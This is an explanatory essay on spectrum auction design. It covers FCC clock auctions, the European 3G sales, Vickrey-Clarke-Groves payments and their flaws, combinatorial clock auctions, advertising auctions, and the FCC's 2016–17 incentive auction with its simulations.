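The FCC later adopted clock auctions, including in its auction of 2016–17. Some of them sold interchangeable blocks of spectrum, so bidders asked for a quantity rather than a particular frequency. For its 2026 sale, Auction 113, the FCC returned to selling specific licences. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) calls the format "clock-1", because the supply of each item is one, and describes it as very similar to that of the earlier Auction 108.

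According to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), the FCC begins each round by announcing a starting price and a higher clock price for each licence, for example $10 million and $11 million. A bidder says whether it wants the licence at prices in that range and can name a price at which it would drop out, such as $10.6 million. The price of a licence keeps rising while more than one bidder remains. As in 1994, bidding stays open on every licence until it can close on all of them. A version of the activity rule also survives. According to PolicyRisk's *FCC Auctions 200 Wireless Licenses*, a bidder can keep or lose eligibility during the auction but cannot gain any.

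Bidding began on 2 June 2026 in the first auction since the FCC's legal authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Seventeen bidders competed over 72 rounds and bid more than $3.5 billion (Broadband Communities, *First FCC spectrum auction in 4 years yields $3.5 billion*, 2026). These figures cannot show whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most, because nobody knows bidders' values outside laboratory experiments.

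The FCC has taken price-setting away from bidders, as Banks and colleagues recommended. But Auction 113 had no package bids, so a company that needed two licences still risked winning only one.

### Similar auctions in Europe

The experimenters recruited their bidders, so they could not test whether a format would discourage companies from entering. Auctions of third-generation (3G) mobile phone licences in nine European countries in 2000 and 2001 provided evidence on this. Most were ascending auctions related to the American format. The licences were similar, and most analysts expected them to be worth roughly the same per head across Western Europe. But Klemperer (2001) reports in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* that revenue ranged from €20 per head in Switzerland to €650 in the United Kingdom.

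| Country | Bidding in 2000 | Licences | Bidders | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March–April | 5 | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July | 5 | 6 | €170 |
| Germany | July–August | 4 to 6 | 7 | €615 |
| Italy | October | 5 | 6 | €240 |
| Switzerland | November–December | 4 | 4 | €20 |

The British government first planned to sell four licences, but the country already had four mobile operators. These operators had brands, customers and masts, so they could always outbid a newcomer in an ascending auction, and newcomers might not have entered. Klemperer, the government's main adviser on auction theory, and his colleagues therefore designed a hybrid auction that would have ended with sealed bids. When a fifth licence became available, at least one newcomer was certain to win, so they switched to an ascending auction, and nine newcomers took part.

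The Netherlands used the British rules with five licences and five existing operators. The strongest potential newcomers formed partnerships with those operators, and only Versatel, a weak company, bid against them. It dropped out after a rival sent it a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. The government had expected almost €10 billion and received less than €3 billion.

Italy tried to prevent a repeat by reserving the right to withdraw a licence if there were too few serious bidders. Six companies bid for five licences, and one quit within two days. In Switzerland, nine companies were interested, but the government allowed them to combine, and only four remained a week before the auction. With four licences on sale, they paid little more than the minimum price, which the government had set very low.

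Falling enthusiasm for 3G explains part of the decline, but a week before the Swiss auction was due to begin, analysts still expected it to raise €400 to €600 per head. Timing also cannot explain why Germany raised more than three times as much per head as the Netherlands at almost the same time.

The number of bidders alone also does not easily explain Germany's result, since only seven companies took part. Its rules were different in that companies bid for twelve blocks of spectrum and could win two or three each, so there could be four to six winners. A strong company therefore had a reason to keep bidding to try to push a rival out. But this design did not guarantee a good result. Austria used a similar one in November and raised only €100 per head.

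Klemperer thinks that sealed bids would have done better in the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland. A strong company that does not know how much it needs to offer may offer too little, which gives a weaker one some hope of winning. The disadvantage is that the licence may go to a company that values it less. Klemperer is judging other people's designs against one he helped to invent, and none of the three countries tried it. But he had predicted the Dutch failure in print before the auction, and there is some evidence from Denmark, which used sealed bids in September 2001 and raised €95 per head, compared with about €45 each in Belgium and Greece earlier that year. He attributes the generally low revenues of 2001 to changed valuations rather than poor design.

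Revenue is also an incomplete measure. Minimum prices helped Belgium and Greece raise their €45, but each was left with an unsold licence that could have gone to another competitor.

### Who deserves the credit?

In 1994 *Fortune* described the FCC's auction as the most dramatic example of game theory's new power. McAfee and McMillan, who were involved in the auction, made a more modest claim in 1996, writing that the real value of the theory lay in developing intuition. In their experience, simple models that isolate one effect were more useful than complicated ones meant to capture everything. The example with licences A and B is a simple model of this kind. It shows why closing the licences one by one is risky, though it does not predict what anyone will bid.

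Banks and colleagues doubt that such intuition was reliable. The case for open bidding rested on the idea that a licence is worth much the same to everyone, and that bidders differ mainly in what they know. Banks and colleagues write a licence's value to bidder *i* as α*Pᵢ* + (1 − α)*v*, where *Pᵢ* is private to that bidder and *v* is common to all. The theorem that open bidding raises more revenue assumes that α is close to zero, and nobody knows how to measure α for a radio licence. If it were close to zero, almost any allocation would be efficient, and Congress's main goal would be easy to meet. For intermediate values of α, there may be no equilibrium. This is a serious objection to using the theorem, though less so to open bidding itself, which also lets bidders who want complementary licences see how much a package will cost.

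The philosophers of science Francesco Guala and Anna Alexandrova give most of the credit to experiments and to practical knowledge that nobody had written down as theory. No model covered the complete set of rules, and a rule that works well alone may work badly with others. The designers therefore had to build the whole auction, then test and adjust it. The Arizona results fit this account. No theorem predicted that a looser activity rule would raise efficiency by eight percentage points, or that bidders would place bids only to cancel them a round later.

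Weisman (2020), in *Auction Theory e Ingeniería Económica*, also denies that theory provided a blueprint. In his view, theory shows what is impossible and suggests courses of action that people must then judge by other means. This gives theory a smaller role than *Fortune* did, but an important one. The experimenters could test a simultaneous close and an activity rule only because auction theorists had proposed them.

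The economist Edward Nik-Khah points out that telephone companies were paying many of those theorists, and argues that the auctions reflect the companies' commercial interests. For example, a regional company had reason to hire economists who would warn against package bids, because the threshold problem means such bids tend to help national bidders and hurt regional ones. Roth raised the same possibility in a footnote and left it to "a more careful historian". He added that designers also like to see their own designs adopted. That applies to experimenters too, since two of Banks's co-authors, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith, had helped invent package auctions in 1982.

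A proposal can serve its sponsor and still be a good rule. The Arizona experiments, in which no telephone company was bidding, provide some evidence on whether the simultaneous close and the activity rule work. In those experiments, the format was highly efficient when licences were not complements and much less efficient when they were. But experiments test only the designs that somebody proposes, so they would not reveal whether the companies' interests had kept a better design off the FCC's agenda.

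## Vickrey prices in real auctions

The FCC chose its format without a proof that honest bidding was in bidders' interest, although an auction with such a proof already existed. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) had extended Vickrey's second-price rule to a much wider class of decisions, including the sale of many items to bidders who want packages. The resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is strategy-proof even when items are complements, and honest bids give the items to those who value them most. Yet Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had ever used the general version in real commerce.

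### How the payments work

Each bidder reports a value for every package she might want, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the loss that her presence causes the other bidders. For bidder *i*, the payment is

*pᵢ* = *Wᵢ* − *Vᵢ*

where *Wᵢ* is the highest total value the others could have had if she had stayed away, and *Vᵢ* is the total value they get with her there. With a single item, the runner-up loses something worth the second-highest bid, so the formula gives the second price.

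Her profit is the true value of what she wins, plus *Vᵢ*, minus *Wᵢ*. She cannot influence *Wᵢ*, which depends only on other people's reports. She therefore wants the seller to maximise the sum of her own true value and the others' reported values, and the seller does that if she reports truthfully.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of an older theorem that, under weak assumptions, an auction must use VCG payments if it is to make honest reporting a dominant strategy, always allocate efficiently and charge losers nothing.

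Winners may pay nothing at Vickrey prices. In an example from *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022), bidder 1 offers 10 for A and B together and nothing for either alone. Bidder 2 offers 10 for A, and bidder 3 offers 10 for B. Bidders 2 and 3 win because their bids total 20, and each pays nothing.

| Winner | Others' best total without this winner | Others' total with this winner | Payment |
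|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Without bidder 2, the highest total value the other bidders could get is 10, whether bidder 1 gets both items or bidder 3 gets B. With bidder 2 in the auction, bidder 3 gets B, so the others' total value is still 10. Bidder 2 doesn't reduce the others' total value and therefore pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3, so the seller receives nothing for the two items, although bidder 1 offered 10 for them.

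All the theorem's premises hold here. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy and the allocation is efficient, but the theorem does not cover revenue. The seller would have received 10 if bidder 3 had not bid, so an extra bidder can reduce revenue to zero. Two bidders who value their items at only 2.50 each, and would lose if they bid honestly, can win for free by agreeing to bid 10 each. A single bidder can do the same by bidding under two names.

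The payments also discourage useful mergers. Bidders 2 and 3 make a joint profit of 20. If they merged before the auction, they would have to pay 10 to outbid bidder 1, so they would merge only if that made the two items worth at least 10 more to them. The theorem concerns what a given set of bidders should report, so it does not cover decisions, such as mergers, that change who bids.

The problems arise because bidder 1 wants both items or nothing. If she also valued each item at 5 on its own, each winner would pay 5 and the seller would get 10. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that these problems with revenue, collusion and false names cannot occur if the items are substitutes for every bidder. If even one bidder treats some items as complements, the other bidders can have values that produce all three problems. Package bidding is most useful when bidders treat items as complements, which is also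 when the mechanism is least dependable.

Such outcomes occurred in the last stage of the FCC's 2016–17 auction, in which companies that had already won spectrum bid for particular frequencies. According to *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, revenue in that stage was often low, and in three cases it was zero.

### New Zealand's second-price sales

Low payments in second-price auctions became a political problem in New Zealand before the FCC had sold any spectrum licences. New Zealand began selling spectrum rights in 1990 and, on the advice of the consulting firm NERA, used a separate second-price sealed-bid auction for each licence. Milgrom (2004) reports in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, while another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

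McAfee points out in *Auction Design for the Real World* that the government had set no reserve price. The government also published the bids. A notice in the New Zealand Gazette lists every bidder's name and offer for one set of frequencies, so anyone could work out how much more than the price a winner had been willing to pay. The government soon switched to first-price sealed bids. That hid the winners' profits but did not guarantee higher prices, because bidders offer less when they must pay what they bid.

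Milgrom thinks the more serious mistake was to sell similar licences in separate auctions. Seven nationwide television licences were nearly identical. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six, won one and paid NZ$100,000. BCL bid about NZ$255,000 on only one and paid NZ$200,000. Sky Network TV paid NZ$401,000 for each of its four. A company that wanted one licence had to guess which would attract the least competition, or bid on several and risk winning too many.

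The second-price theorem assumes that a bidder knows what the licence is worth to her regardless of what happens in the other auctions. This assumption fails when licences are substitutes, because a second licence is worth less to a company that already has one. If every bidder had wanted only one licence, the government could have made bidding one's true value a dominant strategy again by holding a single auction in which the seven highest bidders each paid the eighth-highest bid.

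Other economists judge the sales less harshly. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices for cellular spectrum were very similar to those in American auctions, after adjusting for demographic differences. Martin Cave writes that prices were unexpectedly low in some bands with little competition, but that people otherwise considered the sale a success. Jackson (2009), a member of the NERA team, writes in *Coase and the New Zealand Spectrum Reforms* that the government had asked its consultants to find ways to maximise economic efficiency but only to examine financial returns. A firm that pays NZ$6 for a licence nobody else wants may well be its best owner. A reserve price would have spared the government much of the embarrassment without changing the incentive to bid honestly.

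### Secrets, budgets and computation

Several of Rothkopf's objections would apply even if revenue were high. One is that an honest bid reveals valuable information. Suppose a construction firm bids its true cost of $100 million for a government contract, and the next-lowest bid is $150 million. Under the second-price rule, the firm wins and receives $150 million. But if the bids are public, the banks, unions and licensing boards it still has to negotiate with know that it has $50 million to spare. The firm would have done better to bid more than its cost.

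The premise that the firm's bid affects it only through the auction fails here. Encryption could keep the bids secret, and Ausubel and Milgrom consider bid disclosure a less fundamental problem than low revenue. They note that people routinely tell eBay the most they would pay.

Budget limits cause a different failure. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, company A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can't bid more than $1.2 billion. Company B wants one licence and bids its value of $800 million. Company C will bid either nothing or $1.1 billion for one licence, and A doesn't know which.

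| C's bid | What A should win | What A must bid for one licence | What A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both licences | Less than $400 million | $800 million |
| $1.1 billion | One licence | More than $800 million | $800 million |

If C bids nothing, A's bid of $1.2 billion for the pair has to beat B's bid plus A's own bid for one licence, so A must keep its single-licence bid low. If C bids $1.1 billion, A needs a high single-licence bid to beat B. No bid is best in both cases, so A has no dominant strategy, even though it can easily afford the $800 million it would pay. The proof assumes that bidders can always bid their full value. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million, and the seller could not tell this from the bids.

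The third difficulty is computation. Finding the best combination of package bids can be too hard, as the FCC feared in the 1990s, and a VCG auction requires solving the problem again with each winner left out. The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy holds only if the seller finds the true maximum. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen prove in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that with essentially any reasonable approximation, honesty is no longer dominant, because a bidder may gain by misreporting in a way that steers the software towards a better allocation.

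Reviewers asked Rothkopf which of his thirteen reasons was most important. He compared this to asking which of thirteen bullets had killed someone, and said the answer depends on the sale.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Some of the economists who knew these objections best designed the combinatorial clock auction in an attempt to keep most of the incentive to bid honestly while avoiding very low revenue. In *Spectrum Auction Design*, Cramton (2009) describes the version that Britain adopted, which he helped develop.

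1. In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of spectrum, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. Each bid is for a whole package, so nobody risks winning only part of it.
2. In a single supplementary round, bidders can raise their earlier bids and submit sealed bids for other packages. An activity rule limits these bids to amounts consistent with the choices they made in the clock phase.
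3. The seller takes all the bids from both phases and finds the combination with the highest total.
4. Winners make VCG payments unless some group of bidders has offered the seller more. In that case the payments rise just enough to match the offer, staying as close as possible to the VCG payments. Economists describe payments that no group has offered to beat as being in the core.
5. A last round of bidding decides which frequencies each winner gets.

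Marszalec (2017), in *Don't Fear the Simplicity*, illustrates the fourth step with an example. Two local bidders offer 48 and 40 for one item each, and a global bidder offers 60 for both. The local bidders win, and their VCG payments are 20 and 12, or 32 in total. The global bidder offered 28 more than this total, so each winner pays an extra 14, bringing their payments to 34 and 26.

This adjustment prevents the worst outcomes, but truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. If the first bidder bids 38 instead of 48, it still wins, and its payment falls from 34 to 29. No rule that always produces core payments can be strategy-proof. Cramton argued that the rule minimizes the incentive to misreport and that the auction therefore encourages truthful bidding. In theoretical work on a market like Marszalec's, however, equilibrium bids were far from truthful.

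Marszalec tested the pricing rules in laboratory sealed-bid auctions without a clock phase. Bidders did not default to bidding their true values under the core rules, and they often bid above equilibrium under every rule. The pure VCG auction was the least efficient, mainly because some bidders seem to have tried to collude. The simplest rule, under which winners pay what they bid, raised the most revenue and was no less efficient than the core rules. The experiment had only two items and three bidders, so it can't show how the rules perform when bidders must choose among many packages.

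Governments adopted the new auction quickly, using it for more than 15 spectrum sales worth over $20 billion in total by 2017. One of them, New Zealand's 2013–14 sale of the 700 MHz band, used a simplified version, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

### Bids that affect only a rival's payment

Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that the auction requires bidders to make some decisions that cannot affect their own results. This problem does not depend on complements and arises even when the items are identical and bidders have simple, well-behaved demand.

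Suppose two companies, Alto and Brio, compete for four identical blocks. When the clock price reaches 10 per block, each asks for two. Supply equals demand, so the clock stops, and each company has bid 20 for two blocks. In the supplementary round, Brio can also bid for all four. It chose two blocks over four at a price of 10 each, so the activity rule limits its bid for four to 20 more than its bid for two. That is not enough to displace Alto, which has bid 20 for the other two.

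Brio's bid for four blocks therefore can't win. It also can't change what Brio pays, because that depends on Alto's bids, but it does determine what Alto pays.

| Brio's extra bid for two more blocks | Brio's blocks | Effect on Brio's payment | Alto's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | None | 5 |
| 12 (its true value) | 2 | None | 12 |
| 19 | 2 | None | 19 |

Brio loses nothing by reporting 12, and would lose nothing by reporting 5 or 19. A dominant strategy only has to do at least as well as the alternatives, and here they all do equally well. Rothkopf had seen the same weakness in the ordinary second-price auction, where a bidder who is sure to lose has no reason to bid. In his example, if that bidder stays away whenever she is sure to lose, the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

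But Brio probably prefers that its rival pay more. A competitor that pays more has less money left for masts, and Brio's managers may not want to explain to their board why a rival paid less than they did. Even a slight preference of this kind is enough to make Brio report 19.

This preference also affects the clock phase. If Brio keeps asking for four blocks until the price reaches 15, the activity rule lets it bid up to 30 extra for the second pair, and Alto may have to pay that much. Brio risks being left with blocks it doesn't want, since Alto might give up. Alto may settle for fewer blocks to end the clock phase sooner. Levin and Skrzypacz found a wide range of equilibria, in which bidders exaggerate their demand, understate it or try to drive a rival out. The premise that bidders care only about what they themselves win and pay fails here.

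### Switzerland and Austria

Switzerland used the format in 2012 to sell almost all its mobile spectrum. Two of the three winners, Sunrise and Orange, got the same total amount of spectrum in somewhat different bands, but Sunrise paid 482 million francs and Orange paid 155 million. Swisscom, the market leader, got far more than either and paid 360 million.

Somebody may have driven up Sunrise's payment, but honest bids can also produce such a gap. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two bidders compete for two identical items. The first offers 12 for one and 13 for both, and the second offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item and pays what the other would have gained from a second item, so the first pays 8 and the second pays 1. Without knowing how much the Swiss companies valued extra spectrum, we can't tell which explanation is right.

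The Austrian spectrum auction of 2013 provides better evidence for Levin and Skrzypacz's argument. Three operators paid a total of €2 billion, and the regulator attributed the high prices partly to aggressive bidding. The companies submitted more than 4,000 supplementary bids, about 65% of them for large packages, many close to the limit of half the spectrum. Three companies can't all win half, so most of these bids had little chance of winning, but they could raise what rivals paid. Companies that wanted to raise one another's costs would be expected to bid this way, but a company might also do so because it values large packages or is unsure which bids could still win.

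Several regulators have since chosen simpler formats. Britain used the combinatorial clock auction in 2013 but went back to simultaneous ascending auctions in 2018 and 2021. Austria switched to a plain clock auction in 2019, as did Canada in 2021. Ireland kept the combinatorial format for its 2022 sale. A report for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs on a new auction lists simplicity, transparency, efficiency and realistic revenue among the ministry's aims.

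The simpler formats bring back the incentive to understate demand, which Vickrey pricing was supposed to remove. In a plain clock auction, every winner of a given type of block pays the same final price, so a large company can gain by asking for fewer blocks than it wants. This ends the bidding sooner and lowers the price of every block it wins. Regulators who choose this format knowingly accept this incentive in return for rules and prices that are easier to explain.

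### Online advertising

Vickrey-type pricing has been much more successful in online advertising. By 2014 Facebook was using VCG payments to sell advertisements. Google and Microsoft were selling search advertisements through a related rule, the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click.

Suppose a page has two advertising slots, one that attracts 100 clicks and one that attracts 60. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $5. If they bid honestly, the first advertiser gets the top slot and the next gets the second slot. Without the first advertiser, the second would have had 40 more clicks, worth $320, and the third would have had 60 clicks, worth $300. The first advertiser's VCG payment is the sum of these amounts, $620.

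| First advertiser's bid per click | Slot | Profit under VCG | Profit under generalised second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (honest) | Top | $380 | $200 |
| $6 | Second | $300 | $300 |

Under the generalised second-price rule, the advertiser does better to bid $6 and take the cheaper slot than to bid its true value, which is the better choice under VCG.

Most objections to VCG are weaker in this market. Each advertiser wants at most one slot on the page, so slots are substitutes and the zero-revenue problem does not arise. The problem can return if the platform sells space that is worth more in combination, and *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* notes that low revenue has become a concern in such sales. An advertiser reports a single number rather than a value for every package, and the platform only has to sort the bids. The platform doesn't publish the bids, and no single sale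 is large enough to cause a political scandal.

Two premises are still doubtful, because many advertisers have budgets and take part in a long series of auctions rather than one. A series of auctions may not be strategy-proof even if each auction is strategy-proof on its own. Rothkopf illustrates this with Alice, who needs a ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000. There is a second-price auction for sand on Monday and another on Tuesday. If she expects little competition on Tuesday, she should bid well below $1,000 on Monday.

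Something similar happened in the market for display advertisements, the banners and pictures on web pages. Exchanges used to sell these by second-price auction. Website owners then began collecting offers from several exchanges at once, so the winner in one exchange still had to beat the winners in the others, and advertisers could no longer treat each auction as a separate sale. Buyers also worried that exchanges were manipulating the second price, the same fear that led Vickrey to propose a trustworthy third party. Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

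## The incentive auction of 2016–17 and its simulations

By 2010 only about 10% of American households with a television still watched broadcasts over the air, while mobile phone companies were running short of spectrum. In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy out some television stations, move the rest into fewer channels and sell the freed frequencies to mobile carriers. The FCC called this the incentive auction. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, report that it cleared 14 channels in the UHF band, raised $19.8 billion from mobile licences and paid $10.05 billion to stations. Of the 175 stations that sold, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a less desirable band.

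The difficult part was assigning channels to the stations that stayed on the air. Two nearby stations interfere if they use the same channel, or sometimes neighbouring channels. With almost 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada, the FCC had to satisfy more than a million interference constraints. Even checking whether a set of stations fits into a set of channels is NP-hard, and finding the most valuable set that fits was computationally infeasible.

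This ruled out a VCG auction. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, point out that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals used to calculate a VCG payment would change that payment by 20 times the value of an average station. They were among the FCC's advisers, and their team proposed a descending clock auction instead.

### How the clock worked

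1. The FCC sets a target for the number of channels to clear. It also gives each station a score, which rises with the population the station reaches and the number of stations it interferes with.
2. A station's offer is its score multiplied by a clock price. The clock starts at $900 and the highest score is 1 million, so the largest opening offer is $900 million. In each round the clock falls by 5% or by $9, whichever is more.
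3. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC runs a program called a feasibility checker. The program searches for a way to fit that station into the remaining channels alongside every station that has already left the auction.
4. If the program finds one, the offer falls. The station can accept the lower offer and continue, or refuse it and leave. A station that leaves gets no money, stays on the air and cannot come back.
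5. If the program finds no way to fit the station, or runs out of time, the station's offer freezes.
6. Once every station has left or frozen, the FCC auctions the freed spectrum to mobile carriers. If they pay enough to cover the frozen offers and some other costs, the frozen stations sell at those offers. Otherwise the FCC lowers its target, which leaves more channels for television, and bidding resumes for any frozen station that now fits.

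The first three targets failed by a wide margin, according to Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*.

| Channels to clear | Stations demanded | Carriers offered |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 19 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 18 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |

A small example from the same economists shows how the clock sets prices. Three stations compete for one remaining channel, and any two of them would interfere. Apex is worth $500 million to its owner, Beacon $300 million and Coast $100 million. All three have the top score, so their offers start at $900 million and fall together. At $500 million Apex, the most valuable station, leaves the auction and stays on the air in the remaining channel. Beacon and Coast can no longer fit, so their offers freeze, and the FCC buys them for $500 million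 each.

The clock does not always do so well. Suppose the stations are in a row with Apex in the middle, so that Beacon and Coast can share the channel with each other but not with Apex. Apex is still worth more than the other two together, so keeping it is best, and with equal scores the clock does keep it. But if Coast were worth $250 million, Beacon and Coast together would be worth $550 million, more than Apex. Apex would still leave the auction first, forcing the FCC to buy the other two. Doubling Apex's score corrects this case but gives the wrong result in the first. Milgrom and Segal point out that no fixed set of scores gives the efficient result for all values.

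They estimated this loss on 202 stations in and around New York, a small enough problem for a computer to solve exactly. In five simulations, the total value of the stations that the clock auction took off the air was on average 5% above the lowest possible. The clock auction also paid stations 24% less than a VCG auction would have. Each VCG calculation took more than 90 days of processor time, compared with an hour and a half for the clock auction.

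### The theorem for owners of one station

Milgrom and Segal proved that truthful bidding is an obviously dominant strategy in any auction of this kind, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating. The theorem applies to an owner of one station who decides only whether to sell it or keep it on the air. Such an owner bids truthfully by accepting every offer above the station's value and leaving when the offer falls below it.

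The proof has the same form as for a rising clock. A bidder who leaves too early earns nothing, and one who stays too long either sells at a loss or leaves later with nothing, whereas a truthful bidder never sells at a loss.

This argument depends on only two rules, that offers never rise and that an owner can leave whenever its offer falls. An owner does not have to understand the scores or trust the FCC's software. If the checker runs out of time on a station that would have fitted, the FCC pays too much for it, but nobody gains a reason to bid differently. A VCG auction lacks this protection. The FCC needed hundreds of small broadcasters to take part, and Milgrom and Segal expected few of them to hire expensive consultants.

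As in any obviously strategy-proof auction, no group of such owners can all gain by deviating together, but one owner can help others without losing anything. If Apex refuses the opening offer, it stays on the air without payment, as before, while Beacon and Coast each receive $900 million instead of $500 million. A separate owner has no reason to help them this way.

### Owners of several stations

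An owner of two stations may have a reason to do something similar. Suppose one firm owns both Beacon and Coast in the original example, where only one station fits.

| Firm's choice | Stations sold | Price of each | Firm's profit | FCC pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid truthfully on both | Beacon, Coast | $500 million | $600 million | $1,000 million |
| Withhold Beacon | Apex, Coast | $900 million | $800 million | $1,800 million |

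If the firm withholds Beacon, that station takes the only channel, and the offers to the other two freeze at the opening price. The FCC buys two stations either way, but in this case it pays 80% more and takes the most valuable station off the air.

Doraszelski and colleagues counted 1,670 eligible UHF stations in 2015, of which 1,368 belonged to owners with more than one station. Most of these chains were long established, but three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015, after the FCC had announced its plans. They sold 19 of them in the auction, mostly at a large profit, and another 26 soon afterwards at a loss. The three firms' overall returns were −24%, 200% and 509%.

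The economists think this pattern fits withholding better than simple speculation. *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a plain-language summary in Microeconomic Insights, adds that a return of 509% would not have been possible without highly strategic bidding, but their own simulations cast doubt on that. In one simulated Philadelphia auction with the target of 21 channels, every station bid truthfully, and 17 stations together worth $178 million sold for $1,005 million. Truthful bidding can be extremely profitable for a firm that owns stations the FCC cannot easily fit into the remaining channels.

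The bids, which the FCC later released, also give some evidence that chains withheld stations. About 54% of independently owned stations took part, compared with 40% of stations in chains. Withholding would produce such a gap, but the gap would also appear if the chains' stations were worth more on the air.

To assess the potential effect of withholding, Doraszelski and colleagues estimated each station's value from data on revenue and past sales. They then compared truthful bidding with equilibria in which owners of several stations could withhold some of them. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4% at the first target and by 13.5% at the final target of 14 channels. Owners of single stations, as a group, gained almost as much as the chains.

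In one of the Philadelphia simulations, the private equity firm NRJ owns one station worth $15.3 million and another worth $0.2 million. If NRJ withholds the cheaper station, it gives up a $40.6 million profit on it, but the clock price at which the more valuable station freezes rises from $129 to $225. NRJ is then paid $51.8 million more for that station, for a net gain of about $11 million.

The increase in payments would have been 71% to 89% smaller under a fairly simple rule that barred owners from withholding a station with a low score while offering one with a higher score.

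These percentages measure the opportunity to withhold stations and do not show how much withholding took place. To keep the computation manageable, the economists let owners withhold stations in only one local market at a time and assumed that every eligible station took part. They consider both assumptions conservative, and their simulated payments were well below the real ones. Milgrom and Segal acknowledge that market power became a more important problem after most of the design was complete, as investors bought up stations.

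The released bids also allow a rough check of whether independent owners, those with only one station, left the auction when the offer fell to their station's value, as they should have. Among independent stations that the economists valued by cash flow, the exit price rose by $1.14 for each extra dollar of estimated value. That is statistically indistinguishable from the expected $1, although the estimates explained only about a fifth of the variation in exit prices. Among independent stations valued only for their licence and tower, the figure was $8.26. Either poor estimates or untruthful bidding could explain this mismatch. The economists assumed truthful bidding and used the comparison to test their estimates, so it provides little independent evidence that owners bid truthfully.

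### Moving to a lower band

The real auction also offered UHF stations a smaller payment to move to the lower-frequency VHF band, and it bought out some VHF stations to make room. An owner with a single station therefore had more than one way to sell, and the theorem no longer applied.

VHF space was limited, so when a station asked to move and the checker found no room, the FCC used the station's fallback bid, which was either to leave the auction or to repeat its previous choice. Only 52% of bids to move to the lower part of the VHF band succeeded, and 13% of bids for the upper part. A station might therefore do better to ask for a VHF channel early, while there was still room, even if going off the air paid more at that moment. The best time to ask depends on what other stations do, and according to Newman and colleagues, no equilibrium strategy is known for this version of the auction.

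### Running the auction again under other rules

There has been only one incentive auction, so nobody can compare its results under different rules. Newman and colleagues, including Milgrom and Segal, used a simulator instead.

The researchers drew a random value for every station from a model, ran the auction under one set of rules, and then ran it again with the same values and one rule changed. They usually repeated this for 50 sets of values. Because both runs in a pair used the same stations and values, any difference between them came from the rule change. The researchers compared the total payment to stations and the "value loss", which is the value that stations lose by going off the air or changing band.

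Nobody knows the stations' true values, so Newman and colleagues used two models of them. The first is an earlier version of the cash-flow model by Doraszelski and colleagues. Newman's team built the second from the released bids. If a station accepted $50 million and refused $47.5 million, for example, they inferred that its value lay in between. For many stations the bids gave much looser limits. Nearly every UHF station took part in the simulated auctions under the cash-flow model, while about 60% did under the bid model, close to the real figure of 64%.

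The table shows average differences in simulations that included the VHF band, except where the comparison removes it.

| Comparison | Cost, cash-flow model | Cost, bid model | Value loss, cash-flow model | Value loss, bid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF only, against UHF and VHF | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Four targets in turn, against starting at the last | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Equal scores, against the FCC's scores | almost +50% | −12% | +25% | −6% |

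The VHF option made the auction much harder to explain to station owners, but in the simulations the FCC paid roughly 20% to 30% more without it.

Across all the experiments, the procedure of working down from a target that was too high raised average cost by 4% to 50%. This happens because a station that leaves during an early stage keeps its right to a channel. Suppose a station called Beacon is worth more than its neighbour Coast, but Beacon's offer freezes during the first stage and Coast then leaves. When the FCC lowers its target, Coast's right to a channel may still block Beacon. If it does, the FCC has to buy Beacon at its high frozen price, although keeping Beacon and buying Coast would have been cheaper and better.

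The remedy Newman and colleagues propose is to hold the carriers' auction first and stop buying as soon as the stations' frozen offers exceed what the carriers will pay. In UHF-only simulations, this brought the cost within about 1% of what it would have been if the right target had been known from the start. In the real auction, frozen offers had passed $50 billion by the end of the first round, more than twice what carriers went on to offer, but the first stage continued for a month.

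The results on population were much less clear. The FCC included population in the score so that it could offer less to stations with small audiences, which would probably accept less. A coalition of such stations objected strongly. Under the cash-flow model with VHF included, scoring by interference alone raised costs by 24%, which supports the FCC's choice. But in UHF-only simulations with the same model, it lowered costs by 7%. Under the bid model, every alternative tested was cheaper on average than the FCC's formula.

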